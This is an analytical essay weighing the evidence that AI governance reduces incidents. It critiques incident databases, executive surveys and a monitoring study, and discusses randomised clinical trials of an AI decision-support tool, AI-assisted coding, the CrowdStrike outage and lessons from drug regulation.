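Five of the six governance measures that Ponemon tracked in both years became less common. For example, the share of organisations with a strict approval process for AI fell from 45% to 38%, and the share that trained employees on AI risks fell from 36% to 30%. Only adversarial testing became more common, rising from 22% to 25%. Meanwhile, AI-related security incidents rose from 13% to 21%, and incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%.

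The change between the two years doesn't show that weaker governance caused more incidents. ComplexDiscovery points out that each year's study draws a different set of organisations, so no individual company necessarily weakened its governance. Companies were probably also using more AI in the second year, which would raise the number of AI-related incidents even if governance hadn't changed.

The researchers didn't choose the organisations at random, and they believe their sample leans towards those with mature privacy and security programmes. They also didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed.

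#### What breached companies can tell us

A study like this can compare how much breaches cost, since every organisation in it had a breach. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in their security work averaged $4 million per breach, while those that used none averaged $5.93 million. The first group took 215 days to find and contain a breach, and the second took 280.

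Those gaps are large, but they are in the size of losses, not the number of incidents, and security automation is different from governing a customer assistant. A company that can afford such tools probably has better security staff too. The study doesn't adjust for that, so it doesn't show how much of the $1.93 million gap comes from the tools.

### A study of 480 public incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) appear to offer much stronger evidence for monitoring. They narrowed 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database to 480 by keeping those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance and removing cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They used software to search the reports and accompanying data for signs that each organisation had met nine requirements from the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR,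 the EU's data protection law.

An organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had brought the other 456 to light. The two groups looked very different:

| | Detected internally | Detected by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 24 | 456 |
| At least partly met the EU's monitoring requirement | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| High or moderate alignment with NIST's framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

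Mumtaz and colleagues call internal monitoring "a strong indicator of better compliance" and say it is plausibly a cause. They also warn that organisations with internal monitoring may be better governed in general, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix quietly. Both warnings are sensible, but the study has more basic problems.

#### The result is partly built into the method

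The software used monitoring keywords and how the incident came to light to decide whether an organisation had met the EU's monitoring requirement. Mumtaz and colleagues then compared compliance between incidents that came to light in different ways, so how an incident came to light affected both its compliance result and the group it was placed in.

Suppose the retailer's monitoring catches its assistant quoting wrong prices. The incident would be recorded as "detected internally", which is itself evidence that the retailer monitors the assistant. It would be very strange if most such cases failed a test for monitoring. The reported significance test (p < 0.001) shows only that the two measures are related, which they were bound to be because they overlap in this way.

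#### Missing evidence counts as missing monitoring

The study counts 77.1% of incidents as failing the EU's monitoring requirement because the reports contain no evidence of monitoring. But most reports in the database come from outside the company, and a journalist writing about a chatbot that insulted a customer has little reason to mention how often the company reviews its logs.

The study treats missing information differently for the GDPR. Mumtaz and colleagues classified 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which that law applied as having insufficient evidence. If they had classified most of the 77.1% the same way, their main finding would have been that news reports rarely describe monitoring, which is much less alarming.

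"Failing" is also an odd word here. The EU's monitoring requirement doesn't apply yet, so a company whose system failed in 2021 couldn't have broken it.

#### Some of the NIST labels are wrong

The study assigns its results to numbered categories in NIST's framework, but its descriptions of them don't match the text that NIST published in 2023:

| Category | Description in the study | What NIST's text covers |
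|---|---|---|
| Manage 1 | Ongoing monitoring | Prioritising and responding to the risks a company has found |
| Manage 2 | Risk response | Planning how to increase benefits and limit harm, including ways to deactivate a system |
| Manage 3 | Communication | Risks and benefits from suppliers and other third parties |
| Manage 4 | Decommissioning | Plans for monitoring, response, recovery and communication |
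| Govern 4 | Accountability structures | A culture in which teams consider and communicate risk |

NIST deals with accountability structures mainly under Govern 2. Monitoring after release belongs under Manage 4, where decommissioning is one item among several.

The mistakes change the meaning of the software's counts but not the counts themselves. For example, the study reports a 57.5% success rate for Manage 4, but that figure is the share of incidents that involved some kind of recall, suspension or removal. Even that share is uncertain, since Popchanovska and colleagues put restrictions and withdrawals at only 20–25%. The gap may come partly from differences between the samples, but a search for words like "shutdown" can also pick up articles in which somebody only called for one.

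#### Compliance isn't the same as fewer incidents

Even with perfect coding, the study couldn't show that monitoring prevents incidents, because all 480 cases are incidents and none are systems that ran without trouble. Mumtaz and colleagues use the 24 internally detected cases to suggest that compliance with the EU Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%. Higher compliance would improve paperwork and process and might reduce harm, but the study doesn't measure whether it does.

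The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents shows that when an AI failure becomes public, the company's own monitoring is rarely credited with finding it. Companies may still detect more than 5% of their failures, because those they catch early may never become public.

### Why public counts aren't rates

Stanford's AI Index reports 362 public incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The rate of incidents did not necessarily rise, although people often cite the higher count as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous or that governance is failing.

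Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of AI use, such as the number of companies using AI or the number of tasks they give it. Incidents per use fell by about 22% if AI use doubled between the two years, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. The database doesn't record use, so its counts can't show whether the rate rose or fell.

The incident count is also unreliable. A case enters the database only if somebody learns about it, reports it and submits it, and an editor accepts it. According to People Matters, 2,000 technology executives surveyed by IBM in early 2026 reported an average of 54 AI-related incidents per organisation in the previous year. If each executive represented a different organisation, those organisations had about 108,000 incidents, roughly 300 times as many as the database lists for the whole world in 2025. IBM's respondents probably counted many small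 problems that would never make the news, so a change in what reporters find interesting could easily move the public count by 55%.

More recent counts have the same limits. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that the database added 179 new incidents between August and October 2026, about half the total for all of 2025. Some of the increase may be real, since companies have given AI agents much more access this year. But journalists have also been paying more attention to agents, and editors can add a case long after it happened.

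Public counts are better for learning what kinds of failure are possible. The retailer could read about chatbots that invented refund policies and add those cases to its test set without knowing how common they are.

### What surveys of executives compare

Surveys could do better, because they can include companies with and without incidents. But the surveys linking AI governance to good results measure at least three different outcomes: business benefits, the size of losses, and the number of incidents. Sponsors tend to present all of them as one argument for governance.

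#### Business benefits

EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that, in a 2025 survey of 975 senior leaders, companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were more likely to report improvements in revenue growth, cost savings and employee satisfaction. BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,221 people in 2025 about "responsible AI", a common name for this kind of governance. Their research has found that companies that lead in responsible AI are twice as likely as others to get business benefits from it.

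Neither result is about harm, and a company can increase its revenue with an assistant that overcharges people. Growth may also lead to more oversight, rather than result from it, because a growing company can more easily afford an oversight committee. BCG's result is almost true by definition, since a company with a more thorough programme has more to benefit from.

#### Size of losses

EY also found that companies that reported losing more than $10 million because of AI risks had an average of 4.5 out of ten of the correct controls in place, while those that reported losing $1 million or less had 6.4.

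This is among the better findings in the surveys. Company size alone probably doesn't explain it, because large companies would likely have both bigger losses and more controls, which is the opposite pattern. But the executives reported both the losses and the controls themselves, and those whose companies had just lost $10 million may have been more willing to admit to gaps. A company's total loss also depends on both the number of incidents and how bad each one was, and EY's figures don't separate the two.

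Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* draws on responses from 1,500 leaders and claims that good practice leads to 39% lower incident costs and 18% lower severity. Infosys sells AI and consulting services. Only 2% of companies met its standard for good practice, which would be about 30 companies if each leader represented a different one.

The German trade site Springer Professional makes clear that the 39% refers to the cost of each incident. That matters a lot, because better detection can lower the average cost without preventing anything. Suppose two companies each have two incidents costing £500,000 and 18 costing £20,000:

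| | Finds everything | Finds the large incidents and three small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of those incidents | £1.36 million | £1.06 million |
| Average cost per incident | £68,000 | £212,000 |

The company that looks harder for incidents appears to have cut its cost per incident by 68%, although both companies suffered the same harm. There is no way to tell how much of Infosys's 39% comes from looking harder. According to Springer Professional, the study advises others to learn from leaders that have already experienced a wide range of AI incidents. Those leaders may have more incidents than other companies, or may just notice more.

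#### Number of incidents

EY reports that companies with a clear set of responsible AI principles "experienced 30% fewer risks" than those without. EY seems to have counted how many kinds of risk had hurt each company, such as biased outputs or breaking AI regulations, not how often each occurred. Bias would count once whether a company discriminated against one applicant or a thousand.

Nearly every company in these surveys reported some kind of trouble. In EY's survey, 99% of companies had lost money because of AI risks, and in Infosys's survey, 95% had had an incident within two years. Asking whether a company has ever had an incident therefore shows little difference between companies, as did asking about policies in EY's September 2026 survey.

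BSI's figures leave more room for a comparison, but BSI's summary doesn't make one. It says that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and that 38% have a governance programme. Suppose the two figures describe the same organisations. The overlap could be anywhere between these extremes:

| | Failure rate with a programme | Failure rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 34% | 100% |
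| Largest possible overlap | 100% | 60% |

The published percentages are consistent both with governance preventing most failures and with every governed company having a failure. BSI could show which is closer to the truth by publishing a single table from its own data.

The trend over time doesn't show whether governance reduces incidents either. BSI's earlier *Trust in AI* reported that 24% of business leaders had a governance programme. If that share really has grown to 38%, governance became more common while three quarters of organisations were still having failures. But companies were also adopting more AI, and nobody knows how many failures they would have had without the extra governance.

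IBM's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the survey of 2,000 technology executives that found an average of 54 incidents, comes closest to comparing how often incidents occur with more and less governance. According to a news summary of the findings, organisations with controls built into their AI systems reported 25% fewer incidents. IBM (2026) also says that such organisations deploy 16 times as many AI agents as those relying on manual governance, and have 18% higher operating margins.

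If all three figures compare the same two groups, the better-governed companies had about 95% fewer incidents per agent (0.75 divided by 16 is about 0.05). The groups are probably very different kinds of company, though governance could be that effective. A bank that runs thousands of small agents has to automate its controls, and many of those agents may do low-risk work such as sorting emails. A company with three agents can have a person check them, but they might do riskier work such as approving loans.

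#### A simulation that looks like a finding

The strongest claim about frequency comes from a computer simulation by the consultancy PwC. It compared two kinds of hypothetical company over five years, one that only met its legal requirements and one that spent an extra 10% of its AI budget on responsible AI. *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) reports that a strong programme reduced the frequency of incidents "by as much as half".

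One of the model's 22 variables was how effective responsible AI is, so the result depends partly on what PwC's experts assumed about the effectiveness it seems to demonstrate. A company can use such a model to estimate what governance would be worth if it worked that well, but not to find out whether it does.

The model's starting rate, an incident at 2% of companies each year, is also mostly guesswork. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues divided the 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 by about a million organisations that use AI, which gives 0.02%. They then assumed that the database captures one in ten publicised incidents and that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones. These two factors of ten raise the rate to about 2%. With two factors of three, the rate would be 0.2%, and with two factors of 30 it would be 21%.

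The paper describes its results as "directional rather than exact" and explains the calculation openly. The danger is that somebody will quote the 50% figure without mentioning that no real company was involved.

### Why better governance can look worse

A survey with good definitions and a fair sample could still give the wrong answer, because governance affects which incidents companies notice, and companies change their governance after incidents.

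#### Detection bias

Suppose one company has ten AI incidents in a year and its monitoring finds 80% of them. Another has 20 and finds 20%:

| | Strong monitoring | Weak monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 20 |
| Share found | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents reported | 8 | 4 |

The safer company reports twice as many incidents as the other, so ranking the two by their reports would put them in the wrong order. A board that paid managers to keep the number low would give them a reason to stop looking for incidents.

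The company with strong monitoring is four times as likely to notice an incident, so it would have to prevent more than 75% of its incidents before it reported fewer than its competitor. A governance programme that cut incidents by half, an excellent result, would look like a failure in these data.

Dividing each company's reports by the share of incidents it finds would correct the comparison, but companies rarely know that share. A company can estimate it by comparing two separate sources. Suppose the retailer's reviewers find 40 bad answers in a month, customers complain about 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Customers noticed 12 of the 40 that reviewers found, or 30%. If they noticed 30% of all bad answers, there were about 100 in total, and the retailer knows of 58. The estimated total will be too low if customers and reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, as they probably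 do.

Detection bias should matter less for incidents that nobody can hide, such as a death or a public outage. Comparing companies only on these incidents would be fairer, but they are so rare that most companies would have none.

#### Reverse causation

Incidents also lead companies to adopt more governance. In IBM's executive survey, this happened at 40% of the organisations where an AI incident had reached senior leaders.

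An example shows how misleading this can be. Imagine 1,000 companies, none of which has an AI policy. During the year, 300 of them have an incident, and 40% of those then write a policy. Of the 700 that have no incident, 10% write one anyway. A survey at the end of the year would find:

| | With a policy | Without a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Had an incident | 120 | 180 |
| Had no incident | 70 | 630 |
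| Share with an incident | 63% | 22% |

Companies with a policy appear almost three times as likely to have had an incident, but they wrote their policies after the incidents, so the policies had no effect on them. Researchers could avoid this problem by first recording which companies have a policy and then counting only later incidents, but the surveys described here asked about both at the same time.

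The same thing may have affected the data-breach study. The share of breached organisations still writing an AI policy rose from 22% to 33% between the study's two years. Some may have started writing one because of the breach, in which case the unfinished policy would be a result of the breach rather than a cause.

IBM's survey also has a detection problem. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that an incident reaches senior leaders only if somebody escalates it. A company whose customer service department never reported incidents to senior leaders would have answered "no" to IBM's question and looked safer as a result.

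#### Different amounts of AI

Companies that use more AI have more chances to fail and more reason to govern it. EY found that 74% of technology, media and telecommunications companies had a committee overseeing their responsible AI principles, compared with 61% of companies in other industries. EY attributes the sector's greater adoption of such measures to its dependence on technology and data. A study that doesn't adjust for AI use might find more incidents at companies with committees only because those companies use more AI.

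Counting incidents per conversation helps account for differences in usage. If a large retailer has 20 incidents in 10,000 chats and a small one has five in 1,000, the large retailer has four times as many incidents but a lower rate, 0.2% against 0.5%. Even the rates would be misleading if the large retailer's assistant only tracks parcels while the small one's gives advice about medicines. A fair comparison would need companies that use AI for similar jobs, where failures cause similar harm.

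We can't tell whether the favourable surveys overstate or understate the benefits of governance, because they are subject to biases in both directions and we don't know how large any of them are. Detection bias, reverse causation and heavier use of AI all tend to make well-governed companies look worse than they are. Finding a benefit despite all three could reasonably be seen as stronger evidence for governance. But other biases make governance look better, including the general carefulness of companies that adopt it and the commercial interests of the surveys' sponsors.

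## What do trials, field studies and other industries show?

Surveys of executives can't separate the effect of governance from other differences between companies. Some studies isolate effects better by giving an AI tool to some people and not others, or by following the same people before and after a change. The strongest of these evaluate an AI tool or a single safeguard, and none compares companies that run the whole test-measure-learn loop with companies that don't.

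### A randomised rollout in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician still makes every decision.

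*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive it. For the other half, the tool ran unseen and logged the warnings it would have given. The study covers about 40,000 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits chosen at random, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

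In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

This study tests the AI tool, although the tool is itself a safeguard against human mistakes. Random assignment and blind rating make the study much better evidence than any survey of executives. But OpenAI funded it and helped analyse it. The doctors who rated the visits saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. When two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

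#### What changed after the first month

The tool had much less effect on diagnosis and treatment in its first month:

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Penda noticed the problem because it tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly doing better than those who couldn't. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, which earlier testing had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, colleagues and managers also coached clinicians, and Penda showed each clinician how their rate ranked against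 their peers'. Unresolved warnings fell to 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

This is the closest the study comes to testing a governance loop, since Penda ran a limited release, measured it, found a fault and changed both the software and the way people used it. But everyone with the tool got both the faster version and the coaching, so we can't tell which helped, or how much clinicians would have improved with practice alone. The gain is also less certain than it looks in the table. By a rough calculation from the published ranges, a change as large as the one in treatment errors would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The fall in unresolved warnings is more convincing, because the other group's rate didn't fall over the same period.

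Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the group with the tool. One patient died in each group, and in both cases the tool had produced red warnings that might have helped. In the group without the tool, it was running in the background and the clinician couldn't see its warnings. The death in the group with the tool happened in the first weeks, when warnings didn't always appear, so the clinician may not have seen them. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

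#### Did patients do better?

Korom and colleagues couldn't show that fewer errors led to healthier patients. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

A second trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, again randomly assigned Penda's clinicians, this time to find out what happened to their patients:

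| | First study | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Patients or visits | About 40,000 visits, 5,666 of them rated | 9,347 patients analysed |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Extra push to use the tool | Coaching and personal feedback | None |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference |

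Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group but only 401 to the comparison group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The two results are compatible. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for about one patient in 50, so most errors didn't lead to a failure within two weeks. Suppose every failure comes from a treatment error, and the tool prevents 13% of them. Failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to detect that drop reliably, ten times as many as this one had. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest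 changes in rarer events, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

The second trial may also have understated what the tool can do, since nobody pushed clinicians to use it. If some clinicians in its comparison group had used the tool in the first study, they may have kept habits they learned from using it.

A tool can help in individual cases even if average outcomes barely change. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. But a company that collected only success stories like this would conclude that almost any tool works.

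### How accurate is one safeguard?

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 of the tool's red warnings. The experts judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

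Many companies rely on a person having the final say over an AI system. At Penda, people had the final say and the AI's advice was usually good, but experts disagreed with most of what people did with that advice. This shows that a company should measure its reviewers' decisions as well as the system's output. It doesn't show how often a reviewer would catch a bad AI answer, because few of the answers at Penda were bad.

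The first study also shows what the safeguard misses. Doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was red, and in 34% where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%. A red response clearly indicates a higher risk of error, but a company that stopped checking anything marked green would let many errors through. These figures measure the safeguard's accuracy, and they don't show what effect removing it would have.

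### Twice as much code and less human review

Software teams record every change they make, so researchers can follow them for years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year.

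The company reached that point in the tenth month. Changes per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before they adopted AI, and with other developers in the same month. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from a rise across all developers, which may or may not have been due to AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so these estimates are weaker than a randomised trial's.

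Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) didn't become more common as a share of all changes. This is reassuring, as are the similar bug rates that WhatsCode's engineers reported, but reverts are a poor measure of harm.

Engineers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Counting reverts therefore leaves out faults that engineers patch with a new change and faults that nobody notices, such as one that overcharges customers for months. A revert that fixes a misspelt button also counts as much as one that ends an outage. He and colleagues warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew faster than changes overall, but couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

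The number of reverts can also grow even when the share of changes that are reverted does not. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, while all changes rose by 80%. If each revert reflects a fault that reached users, users encountered more faults even though the average change was no worse.

Meanwhile, people were looking at less of the code:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
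| Changes on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes roughly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. With fewer people reading the code, engineers may also notice fewer faults and therefore revert fewer changes.

The study mainly tests AI coding tools. The company also replaced much of one safeguard with another, but it did so for everyone at about the same time, so there is no comparison group for measuring the effect of the switch. Reverts did not jump, which makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but is little evidence against slower damage.

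InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reconsidered its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back changes as its output grew. It makes sense to review controls when the workload doubles, whether or not anyone has shown that the new controls work better.

### CrowdStrike and the update that skipped the stages

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is one of the best-known arguments for staged release. CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, used staged release for only some of its updates. That day it sent out an update that crashed customers' computers around the world.

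CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that made the software check a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20. The mismatch had existed since February, but it caused no trouble in tests or in several earlier customer updates. Those had set the 21st field to accept anything, so the software didn't try to read it until this update.

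CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages. According to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, staff used a new version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update was a different kind of file, which tells the software what threats to look for. Such files hadn't gone through the same tests and reviews, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

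CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, TechTarget reports, but this didn't restart computers that had already crashed. About 99% of installations of the affected type were back online ten days later.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages too. It now sends each new file to successively larger groups, waits after each step to collect data, and rolls the file back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

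This evidence concerns one safeguard, staged release. CrowdStrike's account doesn't compare failure rates before and after the change, and outages this large are too rare for such a comparison to mean much. But the file crashed computers soon after they received it, so releasing it to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed the fault before most customers got the file.

Companies that use generative AI can make the same mistake. The retailer might release each new model to 1% of customers first, but let someone edit the assistant's instructions or its copy of the refund policy for everyone at once. Any of these changes could make the assistant promise wrong refunds, so the retailer should release all of them in stages.

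But a small release is less likely to expose wrong answers from generative AI than crashes like those at CrowdStrike, because wrong answers set off no alarm and may be rare. CrowdStrike might have detected its fault within hours by releasing to a small group, since crashed computers stop reporting to the company and the fault occurred wherever the same conditions arose.

### What DORA finds about speed and failed changes

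DORA, a Google research programme, studies how teams deliver software. Its change failure rate is the share of releases that fail, and its rework rate is the share that teams didn't plan but had to make because of a problem in live use (RedMonk, 2025). A retailer could use both measures for updates to its assistant if it first decided what counts as a failure.

DORA's 2025 report drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses. Its main conclusion, according to Harvey and DeBellis (2025) in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, is that "AI doesn't fix a team; it amplifies what's already there." Sev (2026) reports in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* that teams that used more AI delivered more software but had less stable releases. Working in small batches and having reliable rollbacks seemed to protect them.

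That finding is mostly about AI tools, with some evidence about two safeguards. It fits the case for test-measure-learn governance well but, like the surveys of executives, shows only a correlation.

DORA followed this in May 2026 with a report on AI's return on investment. In the report's model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026). The 6% is a modelled figure, so real teams may see a different rate.

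The same blog post seems to misattribute to DORA a much more alarming figure, a 242% rise in incidents per code change. Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists an almost identical figure among the findings from Faros's own data. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and its customers may not be typical.

Data from other companies are less dramatic. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* finds that change failure rates have become more volatile, with many organisations now about three percentage points away from a 4% benchmark. According to the report, AI has amplified this volatility but didn't create it. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presents data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams. In 22 million runs from August 2026, success rates for teams' main code had recovered from a five-year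 low.

Those results and the steady share of reverts that He and colleagues found can all be true, because a failed test run may reflect a fault that a team caught before it caused an incident. Software teams have spent years agreeing on measures like these, yet they still can't say with confidence whether AI is making releases less safe. Companies that use AI to talk to customers have far fewer agreed measures.

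### What medicine does differently

Medicine has the strictest version of staged release. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes how a new drug reaches the US market. The company first gives the drug to healthy people to check for toxicity, then to patients with the disease, often alongside others who don't get the drug. Large randomised trials then test whether it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then refuse approval.

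The comparison group is one of several parts of this that would transfer to AI. A company that releases a tool in stages already leaves some people without it for a while, and choosing them at random, as Penda did, adds little to the cost. Carpenter doubts that drug companies would run as many randomised trials if the FDA couldn't keep their products off the market. Few AI deployers face a regulator with that power, which may help explain why so few publish trials.

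The FDA also approves a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose. Companies can treat AI the same way by approving an assistant to look up orders, or to issue refunds of up to £20, instead of approving the model for everything.

Regulators sometimes approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Carpenter says this works only if tumour size is a good predictor of survival, and that faster approvals need some follow-up. An AI system's error rate is a similarly indirect measure of harm. At Penda, errors fell, but the researchers couldn't detect any effect on patients.

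Testing after a product's release is often the weak point. In the final episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at the company, says that required testing after a drug goes on sale doesn't always happen. Companies have the strongest reason to test before approval, and regulators have limited resources. In cybersecurity, companies test less before release, but there is a strong custom of outside researchers reporting flaws afterwards, sometimes for a reward. AI companies could adopt that custom more widely. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in how governments regulate it, but its comparison includes weaknesses in both approaches.

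Other parts of the drug system depend on conditions that AI rarely meets. A pill stays the same after its trial, but a supplier can change an AI model within months. The second Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that newer models may perform differently. A drug also has a limited set of approved uses, whereas people can ask generative AI for almost anything and it can answer in many ways, which Microsoft says makes it hard to evaluate.

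Cost and time are also obstacles. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, says in the series that trials of high-risk medical devices can take years and cost millions of dollars, and that delays can put patients at risk. A retailer couldn't justify such a trial for an assistant that tracks parcels, and the model would be obsolete before the trial ended.

Drug makers must also report serious side effects to regulators, who can then spot a rare problem by combining cases from many hospitals. A retailer whose AI assistant misquotes a price usually doesn't have to tell any regulator. If 50 retailers use the same model and each sees the fault once, all 50 may dismiss it as a one-off.
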